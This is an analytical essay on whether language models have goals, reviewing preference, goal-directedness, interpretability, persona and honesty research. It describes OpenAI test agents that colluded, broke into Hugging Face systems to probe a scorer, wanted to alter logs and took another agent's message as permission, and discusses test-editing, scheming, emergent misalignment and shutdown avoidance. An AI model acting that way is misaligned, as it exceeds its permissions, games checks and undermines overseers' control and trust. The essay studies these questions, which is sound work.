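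The test is quite demanding, because the model has to recognise that a better essay makes the outcome more likely and then put in more effort. Preferences might affect conduct more when the connection is simpler. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found this kind of pattern, in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

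*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) infers models' preferences from their choices between real-world tasks instead of from what they say they prefer, and finds that these preferences become stronger and more coherent as models become more capable. Choices between tasks are better evidence that preferences affect conduct than a ranking of kayaks and carbon taxes. But a model could reliably choose translation over data entry when offered both and still do nothing to get more translation work. It would then have a stable preference but not much of a goal, since a goal should also affect what the model does when nobody presents the options.

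### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a way to measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at some quantity, such as the amount of cheese a mouse finds in a maze. The researcher first chooses the quantity. For each average amount of cheese the mouse could obtain, she then works out the policy that obtains it while choosing as randomly as possible in every other respect. The randomness keeps her from building in assumptions about the mouse beyond its interest in cheese. Finally, she takes whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse does and asks how much better it predicts than the assumption that every action is equally likely. For a single choice, we can write the score as

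average of [log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n)]

where p(a) is the probability that the best policy gives to the action the mouse takes, and n is the number of actions available.

Suppose the mouse reaches a junction with two paths and takes the one that leads to cheese 90% of the time. The best policy also gives that path a probability of 90%. The average of log₂ p(a) is then 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. For a random guess it is −1, so the mouse scores 0.53. A mouse that wandered at random would score 0. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1, but so would one that always avoided it, because the researcher considers policies that obtain very little cheese as well as those that obtain a lot. She therefore also has to check whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding the cheese.

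The score makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, which suits systems that pursue an outcome only some of the time. But the score depends on which outcome the researcher chooses. Even the twitching robot would get a perfect score if she chose "making exactly these twitches", so she should choose the outcome before she sees the behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse wants cheese where there is none, no action is better than any other at getting it, so the mouse scores 0 for goal-directedness however eagerly it searches. It is also unclear how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and an agent that wins a tennis match may want to win or to win by a large margin. Finally, if two mice compete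 for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

These are real difficulties, but they don't seem to make the measurement subjective. A train's speed is relative to something else, but once we have chosen the platform as the reference point, it is a matter of fact. Similarly, once we have chosen a quantity and a set of environments, how well an interest in that quantity predicts the mouse's behaviour is a fact about the mouse. Researchers can also separate goals that usually coincide. For example, they can put out two cheeses and some bread and see which the mouse chooses. A researcher who wants to know whether a coding agent aims at working software or only at passing tests can give it tests that faulty software would pass. No finite set of tests will settle every detail of a goal, but this is also true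 of people's goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. This is probably true, but the experiment is weak evidence that researchers can't detect goals. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so their raw weights are hard to compare. Sorting data points into two groups also barely counts as having a goal.

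### Assigned goals and other goals

People assign most of the goals that language models visibly pursue. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) examines how fully models use their abilities to reach an assigned goal. It defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use a capability, so a model doesn't score badly just because the task is too hard for it.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tested how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal, and found that most were not fully goal-directed on its four main tasks. Suppose a model can estimate a box's weight accurately by weighing it several times, and can stack boxes correctly when it knows their weights. When asked to build the heaviest stack it can from a few boxes, however, it weighs each box only once and picks the wrong ones. If its separate abilities should let it succeed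 in 80% of attempts but it succeeds in only 50%, it isn't using them fully. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, which also suggests that models don't always use their full abilities.

One could object that knowing when to use an ability is itself an ability. The model may have weighed each box only once because it didn't realise a second weighing would help. Full goal-directedness also isn't always desirable. Many ethical principles forbid some means to an end, so a model that holds back could be behaving well.

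As with the agent that replaced a firm's accounting software, a model's steady work on an assigned goal doesn't show that it has any other goal. A model could also have a goal that nobody assigned and still do its assigned work well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with unwanted objectives may behave helpfully because doing so serves those objectives. Success at assigned tasks therefore becomes weaker evidence about a model's other goals as models become more capable.

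To find a goal that no one assigned to a model, researchers would have to see the model bring about the same outcome across tasks that don't call for it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention studies in which language model agents' written reasoning showed goals that departed from the agents' instructions. They caution that it is uncertain how often the situations staged in these studies would arise in practice.

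### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another way to look for unassigned goals is to study how models fail. If a model had a settled goal that conflicted with its task, we might expect it to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by running the same model on the same question many times. They divide its average error into two parts:

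error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose two models answer a question with four options, and both choose the correct answer, A, 40% of the time. The first otherwise always chooses B, while the second divides its errors equally among B, C and D. We can represent each answer by a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and measure its error as the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer. The average error is 1.2 for both models. For the first model, bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, which leaves a variance of 0.48 and an error-incoherence of 40%. For the second, bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, so the variance is 0.72 and the error-incoherence is 60%.

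Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were considerably less consistent in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

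Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

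They conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures only a share of the error, so a model that almost never errs can still score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

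In the coding experiments, Hägele and colleagues recorded whether an agent's software passed or failed each test. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its average error on that test is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single test it equals the agent's pass rate, p. An agent that passes 10% of the time therefore has a lower error-incoherence (10%) than one that passes 90% of the time (90%). The agent with the 10% pass rate fails more consistently, but probably because the task is too hard for it and not because it is pursuing some other goal.

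*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar point about the networks that imitated the optimising program. The smaller networks had a large bias because they couldn't follow the right path, and nobody would call them misaligned. Consistent errors like these are therefore weak evidence of a rival goal.

Inconsistent errors are also weak evidence that a model has no goals. Someone who wants to avoid a meeting may claim to be ill one week and too busy the next. Likewise, each instance of a model could pursue one goal throughout a conversation, even if the goals differed between conversations. Hägele and colleagues compare separate attempts, so they would record variance in both cases. Their results do make it less likely, at least for these models and tasks, that one wrong goal produces the same failure every time. They also believe their tasks rewarded roughly what people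 intended, and they expect bias to dominate if developers train highly capable models on a badly specified objective.

A model might want to stay switched on without being instructed to. Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 how it would respond to being disconnected, and it gave a different answer nearly every time. If it had a strong and settled wish to stay on, and reported it honestly, we would expect its answers to agree more. But for open-ended answers like these, the researchers measured how much the texts differed, not what the model would do. It might accept disconnection every time and give different explanations, or resist every time and conceal it.

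## What is found inside language models, and whose goals it would be

Claude Sonnet 4's varied answers about disconnection are compatible with a settled wish that it reports badly, or with no wish at all. Evidence from inside the network could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers would have to find a state that functions as a wish, then show that strengthening or weakening it changes the model's behavior as a stronger or weaker wish would.

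### Standards for beliefs and desires

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for deciding whether an internal state is a belief. Accuracy requires such states to be true, at least on subjects where we expect the system to know the answers. Coherence requires them to fit together, so that a network that represents a claim as true also represents its negation as false. Uniformity requires the same kind of state to appear across subjects. Use requires the states to help produce the output. A good encyclopedia does well on the first three standards but not on use, because its entries don't help it produce any output.

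Researchers usually look for these states with probes. They might label a network's activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" as true and those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" as false, and train a probe on many such examples. One early probe did well on affirmative sentences, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on negated ones, so it hadn't found a general representation of truth. According to Friedman and Duede, later work on larger models found a pattern that holds across different sets of statements, and altering it changes whether the model treats a statement as true. The evidence for accuracy and uniformity is therefore fairly good. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for use unclear.

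Accuracy has no direct counterpart for desire, because an unsatisfied desire isn't defective. We could instead require the state to persist until the desired outcome occurs and then stop driving action. Coherence would demand less of desires than of beliefs, since a person can reasonably want to attend two weddings held at the same time. Uniformity would require the same state to operate in every task relevant to the outcome. Use would require the state to combine with beliefs, so that the system does whatever it represents as likely to bring about the outcome.

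Suppose a network steers a mouse through mazes that contain both cheese and bread, and the mouse always goes for the cheese. If researchers alter the state that registers where the cheese is, and the mouse runs to an empty corner, they have probably changed something like a belief. To find a separate desire, they would have to alter a different state, leave the states that register both positions unchanged, and see the mouse go for the bread whatever the maze's layout. If they can't do this, the network may have only a mixed state that both registers cheese and sends the mouse towards it. The Othello network passes the belief half of this test, because the moves it predicts depend on its record of the board, but that record contains no aim that researchers could change separately.

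A network's training may also bear on whether it has desires. The philosopher Patrick Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI* (abstract on PhilPeople) considers arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems. He observes that many of these systems learn by reinforcement, and that similar kinds of learning are linked to desire in people and animals. In an earlier article, he argued that systems trained by reinforcement are agents, whereas systems that learn to match given answers are not. On that view, a base model isn't an agent, but post-training by reinforcement might make it one. That would still leave open which of its internal states, if any, are desires.

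### A preference that researchers can alter

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a state of this kind in two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They repeatedly offered each model two tasks, recorded which one it chose to do, and worked out a utility for each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations:

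predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at the end of a task's description, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and b were 0, the predicted utility would be (0.5 × 2) + (−0.2 × 1) = 0.8. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector.

On tasks left out of its training, the probe's predictions had a correlation with the utilities of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When whole topics were left out, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. To check whether the probe was only recognising kinds of task, the researchers trained a second probe on a text encoder, a network that turns text into numbers that reflect its content. The second probe predicted the utilities less well. The preference vector also tracked changes in preference. When a prompt stated that the model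 adored or hated cheese, the predicted utilities of tasks about cheese changed closely in line with the model's choices.

A harder test used a prompt that made Gemma adopt an "evil" persona. Under the ordinary assistant persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower on average than harmless tasks on the same subjects. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. With the text encoder, harmful tasks scored lower under both personas, by 3.23 points under the assistant persona and 1.01 under the evil one.

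Gilg and colleagues then altered the state by adding the preference vector to Gemma's activations while it read one of two tasks and subtracting it while it read the other. When the vector was 6% of the activations' typical size, this made Gemma choose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other wasn't, so it could override preferences that post-training had presumably made strong.

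This is good evidence that Gemma's choices between tasks depend on a state that researchers can locate. But the same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen, and the researchers chose which range of strengths to report after seeing the results. They also found that several quite different directions in the activations predicted the model's preferences, so they don't claim to have found the only one.

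It is less clear that the state is a desire. In work on what he calls directive content, Butlin has asked what makes a representation an instruction to act rather than a description of the act as valuable. Altering the state can't settle this by itself, because someone who came to believe that a dish was delicious would order it, just as she would if she suddenly craved it. The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. This may be only because an honest assistant prefers saying true things. But a network might also use one state to mark both what is correct and what is worth doing, in which case beliefs and desires would not be separate at that point in the network.

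The preference vector assigns a value to whichever task the model is considering, but it doesn't represent any outcome that the model is trying to reach, so it isn't a goal either. A model could have a very clear preference vector and still, like the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, make no extra effort to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

An experiment on rhyme provides a closer match for a goal, a state that represented a result in advance and helped to bring it about. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A state representing "rabbit" was active before the model began the line. It influenced the words that followed, and the line ended in "a starving rabbit".

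The philosopher Iwan Williams doubts that states like this are full intentions, because rival endings keep influencing the line after the model has apparently settled on one. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep backup plans in mind, as when someone chooses a restaurant partly because there is another next door in case the first is full. Even if they are right, a plan for one line of verse is a very short-lived goal.

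### What internal evidence leaves open

A probe can succeed for reasons its makers did not intend. If most experts accept every true statement in its training examples, the probe may have learned to detect expert opinion rather than truth. Its results also depend on the choice of labels. Researchers studying the Othello network got very different results when they labelled the squares black or white than when they used labels that depended on whose turn it was.

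Friedman and Duede mainly worry about states that resemble beliefs. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is telling the truth, and plan everything she says around it, without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does and has to fit with the rest of her case, so it would meet several of the standards for belief. To tell the two apart, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. A belief should respond to the evidence, while an acceptance may also change with the stakes. A probe tested in only one setting can't reveal this difference.

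Friedman and Duede therefore argue that researchers can't interpret internal states without studying behaviour in many settings. They compare the problem to research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through an electric field. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. They realised only when they watched the fish catch prey that such broad signals mainly come from other fish, and that prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

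The argument also applies to the preference vector. Gilg and colleagues used choices both to find the vector and to measure its effect. Even calling its high end "liking" assumes that the model isn't like Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-greedy planner, which always picks what it dislikes.

But internal evidence is still useful. Friedman and Duede suggest that researchers could answer many pressing questions about AI systems from behaviour, while largely setting aside whether the systems have mental states. That would be hard when two explanations fit everything researchers have observed. If the mouse has only ever been in mazes where the cheese was in the top right corner, researchers can't tell from its behaviour whether it is seeking the cheese or the corner. Suppose they found an internal state that responds to cheese wherever the cheese is, and altering that state changed where the mouse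 went. They would then have a reason to predict that the mouse will follow the cheese to a new place, and they could test the prediction by moving the cheese.

### Candidates for the owner of a goal

If the preference vector registers a desire, the result for the evil persona implies that the same network wants to avoid harmful tasks in one conversation and to do them in another. This raises the further problem of what has these attitudes, and Beckmann and Butlin discuss six candidates.

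| Candidate | What it is | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that the network's design and weights define | The same weights lie behind every conversation | It is abstract, stays the same during a conversation and behaves very differently across contexts |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | It is concrete and changes over time | One conversation may use several machines, and one machine may serve many conversations |
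| Virtual instance | The model running on one conversation, whatever the hardware | Internal states carry over from earlier words to later ones | It can change character partway through |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last | It lasts as long as the conversation | A new model replaces the old one's internal states |
| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active | Its values and beliefs are more coherent | It starts out with another persona's memories if the character has changed |
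| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona in any conversation | The same character can return in a new conversation | Its separate conversations share no memories |

As Goldstein and Lederman argue, the whole model behaves too differently across conversations to have one set of beliefs and desires. The hardware is also a poor candidate for having them, because a company may process the start of a conversation in New York and the next part in Texas, on machines that are serving other users at the same time.

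Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to the thread. He calls the things we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which avoids assuming that they have genuine minds. The thread and the virtual instance differ only when the software changes models during a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. The new model receives the transcript but not the internal states the old one had built up. If the change came after the words "His hunger", the new model would lack the old one's plan to end with "rabbit" and might finish the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession.

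The thread is a reasonable owner for goals that users assign, but a poor one for goals that a model has and hasn't put into words. If the user has asked for a failing test to pass, the request is in the transcript, so when a new model takes over the thread, it will probably pursue the same result. A goal that existed only in the old model's internal states would be lost.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that anything with a mind lasts through even one conversation with a single model. In his view, only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a language model also draws on stored internal states from earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, the step after the first 100 tokens uses 64,000 separate links to these states, each carrying 128 numbers. This much information isn't necessarily psychological, but links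 like these carry the plan to end with "rabbit", which looks more like a mental state than a transcript does.

### Personas and emergent misalignment

Personas could provide the coherence that whole models lack, but only if they are more than convenient labels for similar conversations. Some of the best evidence that they are comes from an accidental discovery, which Beckmann and Butlin recount. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes expressed hostility to humanity and gave violent or deceptive advice when asked about matters unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

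Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of this misalignment inside smaller models. They prompted a model to display a trait and then to suppress it, and measured the difference between its activations in the two cases. They call this difference a persona vector. They found vectors for evil, sycophancy, a tendency to make things up, and four other traits, including humour. Adding the evil vector to a model's activations made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. The models presumably learned from human writing how a malicious character would talk about dinner guests or politics, so training on bad code only needed to make that character more active.

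Christina Lu and colleagues studied a wider range of characters by having three models play 275 roles, such as a teacher, a ghost and a demon, and comparing the average activations for each role. Four directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles that resemble an AI assistant to fantastical ones.

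So models seem to represent characters in a somewhat orderly way, but this doesn't mean the characters are distinct. Every colour can be described with three numbers, yet colours blend continuously into one another. Beckmann and Butlin's model-persona view requires that a model tend to settle into separate personas and stay in them. They cite partial evidence that this happens. Training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous advice about extreme sports changed models' activations in very similar ways, and a model that turns malicious during a conversation is hard to turn back.

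Beckmann and Butlin also ran their own small experiment on Qwen 3 32B. They started from a conversation that had gradually led the model to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored internal states from the model's own replies towards the assistant persona. They then asked it ten times who it was. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a language model. On twelve other questions, the alteration lowered the model's average score for resembling the conscious character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The result is preliminary and concerns one conversation, but it suggests that a persona depends partly on internal states that carry over between replies, and not just on the text.

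Different personas seem to share some of this machinery. The evil persona's preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15), but a probe trained only on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Adding the assistant's preference vector also changed the choices of all six personas that Gilg and colleagues tried it on. We would expect this if personas use some of the same states to compare tasks but assign the tasks different values. The researchers found no clear sign of one underlying set of preferences behind all the personas. The sharing also had limits, since the assistant's probe barely predicted the sadist's preferences when they trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it.

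### How the answer depends on the unit

Suppose a model's assistant persona always chooses to translate a letter rather than write a phishing email, and its evil persona always chooses the phishing email. Each persona is consistent. If the assistant persona is active in 99% of conversations, ranking the translation above the phishing email predicts 99% of the model's choices. If users bring out the evil persona in half of their conversations, either ranking predicts only 50%.

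The weights are the same in both cases, so the coherence of the whole model depends on what its users do, which would be a strange basis for saying that the model has goals. An interpretationist could consider every possible conversation instead of the actual ones, but would then need a way to decide how much each one counts. A persona or an instance avoids most of this difficulty because it covers a narrower range of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's finding that separate lines of reasoning lead one model to partly different beliefs suggests that the choice of unit matters for beliefs too, even when nobody has asked for a different character.

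An instance can therefore have a fairly definite goal even if the model behind it has none. The instance's goal may be of little use for predicting what the system will do in future conversations. A model-persona's goal would be more informative, since the same character could return in any of those conversations.

### Whether choosing a coherent unit is circular

Beckmann and Butlin say that personas have more coherent values than instances or models do, and they count this in personas' favour. But if we choose a unit because it is coherent, we can't then treat its coherence as a discovery. If a program chooses between any two of tea, coffee and juice by tossing a coin, there are eight equally likely sets of answers to the three pairs. In 1,000 conversations that each cover all three pairs, about 125 will therefore fit the ranking tea, coffee, juice exactly. We could group those conversations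 together and call them a persona that prefers tea. But if we asked the program again, in the same conversations, to choose between tea and coffee, it would pick coffee about half the time.

So we can avoid the circularity by defining the unit by one set of facts and testing its coherence on another. Emergent misalignment passes a test of this kind. Betley and colleagues selected their training examples for insecure code, and the hostility appeared in answers about other subjects. Researchers could likewise use activations to decide which persona is active, then check whether its choices fit together on tasks that weren't used to find it. The separation isn't complete, because Chen and colleagues picked out their persona vectors by prompting for recognisable traits. Beckmann and Butlin also define a persona as having broadly coherent beliefs and values, so the coherence of personas is partly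 a matter of definition. Whether a given model has any personas in this sense is still an empirical question.

Some interpretationists would not object to using coherence in this way, since they already treat it as part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman add that we shouldn't divide the system too finely, which rules out treating each answer as a separate mind. Without a limit like this, coherence norms would have no force, because we could assign any two conflicting attitudes to different owners and nothing would ever be irrational.

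We mostly identify people on other grounds, such as their bodies and memories. After an iron rod passed through his skull, the railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and irreverent, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". But he had the same body and the same memories, and we normally think of him as one man whose character changed. A virtual instance has no body of its own, but it keeps access to the states it formed earlier in the conversation. If that access makes it a single agent, coherence is a test it can fail. Suppose an instance agrees to keep a user's files, then changes persona and deletes them. On the virtual instance view, one agent has acted against its own commitment, whereas on the instance-persona view, one agent made the commitment and another, who remembers it, deleted the files.

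## What follows for attributing and aligning objectives

A user whose files have disappeared probably cares more about what the system will do next than about whether one agent or two were responsible. Telling her that the system has a certain goal may or may not help, depending on what we mean. We might mean only that the goal sums up what the system has done so far, that it also predicts what the system will do in new settings, or even that it will persist as the system is trained further and becomes more capable. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before, and some of the main worries about advanced AI depend on the last.

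### From a summary to a lasting goal

Suppose a coding agent couldn't get its software to pass the tests in 50 projects, and in 40 of them it edited the tests instead. We could fairly summarize this as "it wants the tests to pass, whether or not the software works." To defend this summary, we only have to show that it fits most of the cases and is shorter than a list of them. But "it wants to finish quickly" might fit just as well.

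To predict what the agent will do elsewhere, we need a setting in which these two goals lead to different actions. We could give it a project in which even editing the tests takes hours, and let it stop at any time and report that the tests fail. An agent that wants to finish quickly should stop, while one that wants the tests to pass should carry on. In a check of this kind, Smolin and Wilder's formula for beliefs still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the best models' decisions in new domains and wordings. The evidence about goals is much weaker. Models wrote hardly any better when Zhou and Ackerman offered them outcomes that the models ranked highly.

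A goal that predicts behaviour well today may not outlast the next round of training. Training on insecure code, for instance, changed how GPT-4o answered questions about other subjects. To show that the coding agent's goal persists, developers would have to train it further, for example by rewarding honest reports of failure, and then repeat the test in unfamiliar projects. They would also have to check more capable successors, which might pursue the same goal by new means or drop it. An agent that wanted to keep its goal might behave as its developers wished until the training ended, leading them to think they had changed the goal when they hadn't. To rule this out, they would need evidence from the agent's internals, or from situations that it couldn't recognise as tests.

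### Honesty tests and scheming

Some safety tests already assume that models have beliefs. A model that sincerely repeats a common mistake is inaccurate but honest, so comparing its answers with the truth doesn't show whether it lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, by first finding out what it believes and then pressuring it to say something else. For example, one could ask a model whether a drug has side effects, then have it write to a worried patient on behalf of the drug's manufacturer. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

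This method assumes that the model's answer to a neutral question expresses a belief, and that the model still holds that belief under pressure. The first assumption is safer for capable models, whose stated probabilities predicted their other answers well in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. The second is harder to defend if pressure changes which persona is active. A persona that believed the drug was harmless would be mistaken rather than lying, although the patient would be misled either way. Researchers could check whether the belief has changed by asking the neutral question again in the same conversation, after the pressured answer.

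*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark has more than 1,500 examples in six categories. In one category, private instructions at the start of the conversation give the model the facts, so the researchers don't ask what it believes. This assumes that the model accepts what the instructions state. Even someone who doubts that models have beliefs can learn from the results, because a model that contradicts its own earlier answers under pressure is unreliable whatever the explanation.

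Showing that a model is scheming requires evidence of a lasting goal, whereas showing that it is dishonest requires only evidence that it contradicts something it believes. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines schemers as models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a model must believe that it is in training, want something that training might take away, and intend its good behaviour as a means of keeping it. A model that cheats whenever it thinks nobody is checking is dangerous, but it is a schemer in this sense only if it is also planning for what happens after training.

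### What motivated OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of security exercises. It had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove it had succeeded. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

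Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already obtained flags in a way the exercise didn't allow, and they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for it.

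Much of the evidence comes from reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label every motive they found. They found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 more broadly in gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials. Twenty-five had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help the others. The analysts judged the scorer to be the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to separate, and that it had no time to check the labels carefully.

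The agents' behavior gives METR's account some independent support. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the same report, describes an agent that had been assigning work to many others and hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if the attack was a means to something else.

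The agents were also wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version OpenAI was using didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the agents weren't trying to pass. We can say that they were trying to pass only if we also attribute a false belief to them. There is separate evidence for that belief, because some agents had read about the scoring in the paper that describes ExploitGym and told the others. We therefore don't have to infer both their beliefs and their desires from their choices alone.

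Several other attributions still fit much of the evidence. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions were a primary driver. METR considers this less important, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible to solve properly. But an agent that looked for records of earlier attempts might have wanted to copy them, to see how the scorer had treated them, or both.

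Some agents seemed to care about the group. They risked failing their own tasks to get information that could only help others, and METR didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Most of the agents that took these risks may have had little to lose, because they believed they had already ruined their own chances. One agent with a very large computing budget left hesitated to end its run early for an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to. Another cancelled its experiment minutes before finishing because it thought the benefit didn't justify the risk to its own task. So even agents in the same situation didn't all weigh their own success against the group's in the same way.

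The agents may also have been following one another. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised. When another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, it treated the message as permission and continued. Or the agents may have been acting partly from habit. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training then reinforced this. METR notes that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, which fits a habit of looking around when stuck better than it fits a plan.

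These explanations could all be partly right, but an experiment could help to separate them. Suppose OpenAI told new agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that want to pass should then submit their flags and stop, while agents that want to make the group more powerful should carry on. Agents with a strong habit of searching might carry on too. METR couldn't try this because it had no access to the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI later tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on context, but the fall doesn't show whether the instructions removed the motive or only gave the model a reason not to act on it.

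The agents seem fairly candid in their written reasoning. Redwood Research reports that many agents wanted to alter the records of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. The AI analysts are a bigger worry. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, and they often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically. Davidson argued that interpreters need some charity, but an analyst that is too charitable may find a clear plan in a confused series of attempts.

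METR's account is therefore a good summary of what most of the agents were doing, and it gives some reason to expect similar behaviour when agents face impossible tasks and a scorer they distrust. It isn't evidence of a lasting goal. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both.

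### Which risks need a lasting goal

"Instrumental convergence" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot is an early example. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that highly capable systems will pursue it. The first claim doesn't require any system to have a goal, just as petrol can be useful for most journeys even if nobody is travelling. The second requires a system that has a suitable goal, sees that power would serve it, and has no stronger reason to hold back.

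How long a goal lasts affects how much power is worth seeking. Suppose a coding agent could spend ten hours getting control of more computers, which would save it one hour on each project. Overall, it would lose nine hours if it cares only about its current project, but save 190 if it cares about its next 200. Similarly, an agent that has to finish a report by Friday has a reason to avoid being switched off on Thursday but not on Saturday. The most worrying forms of the argument, in which a system gathers power for years, therefore depend on the system having a goal that lasts for years.

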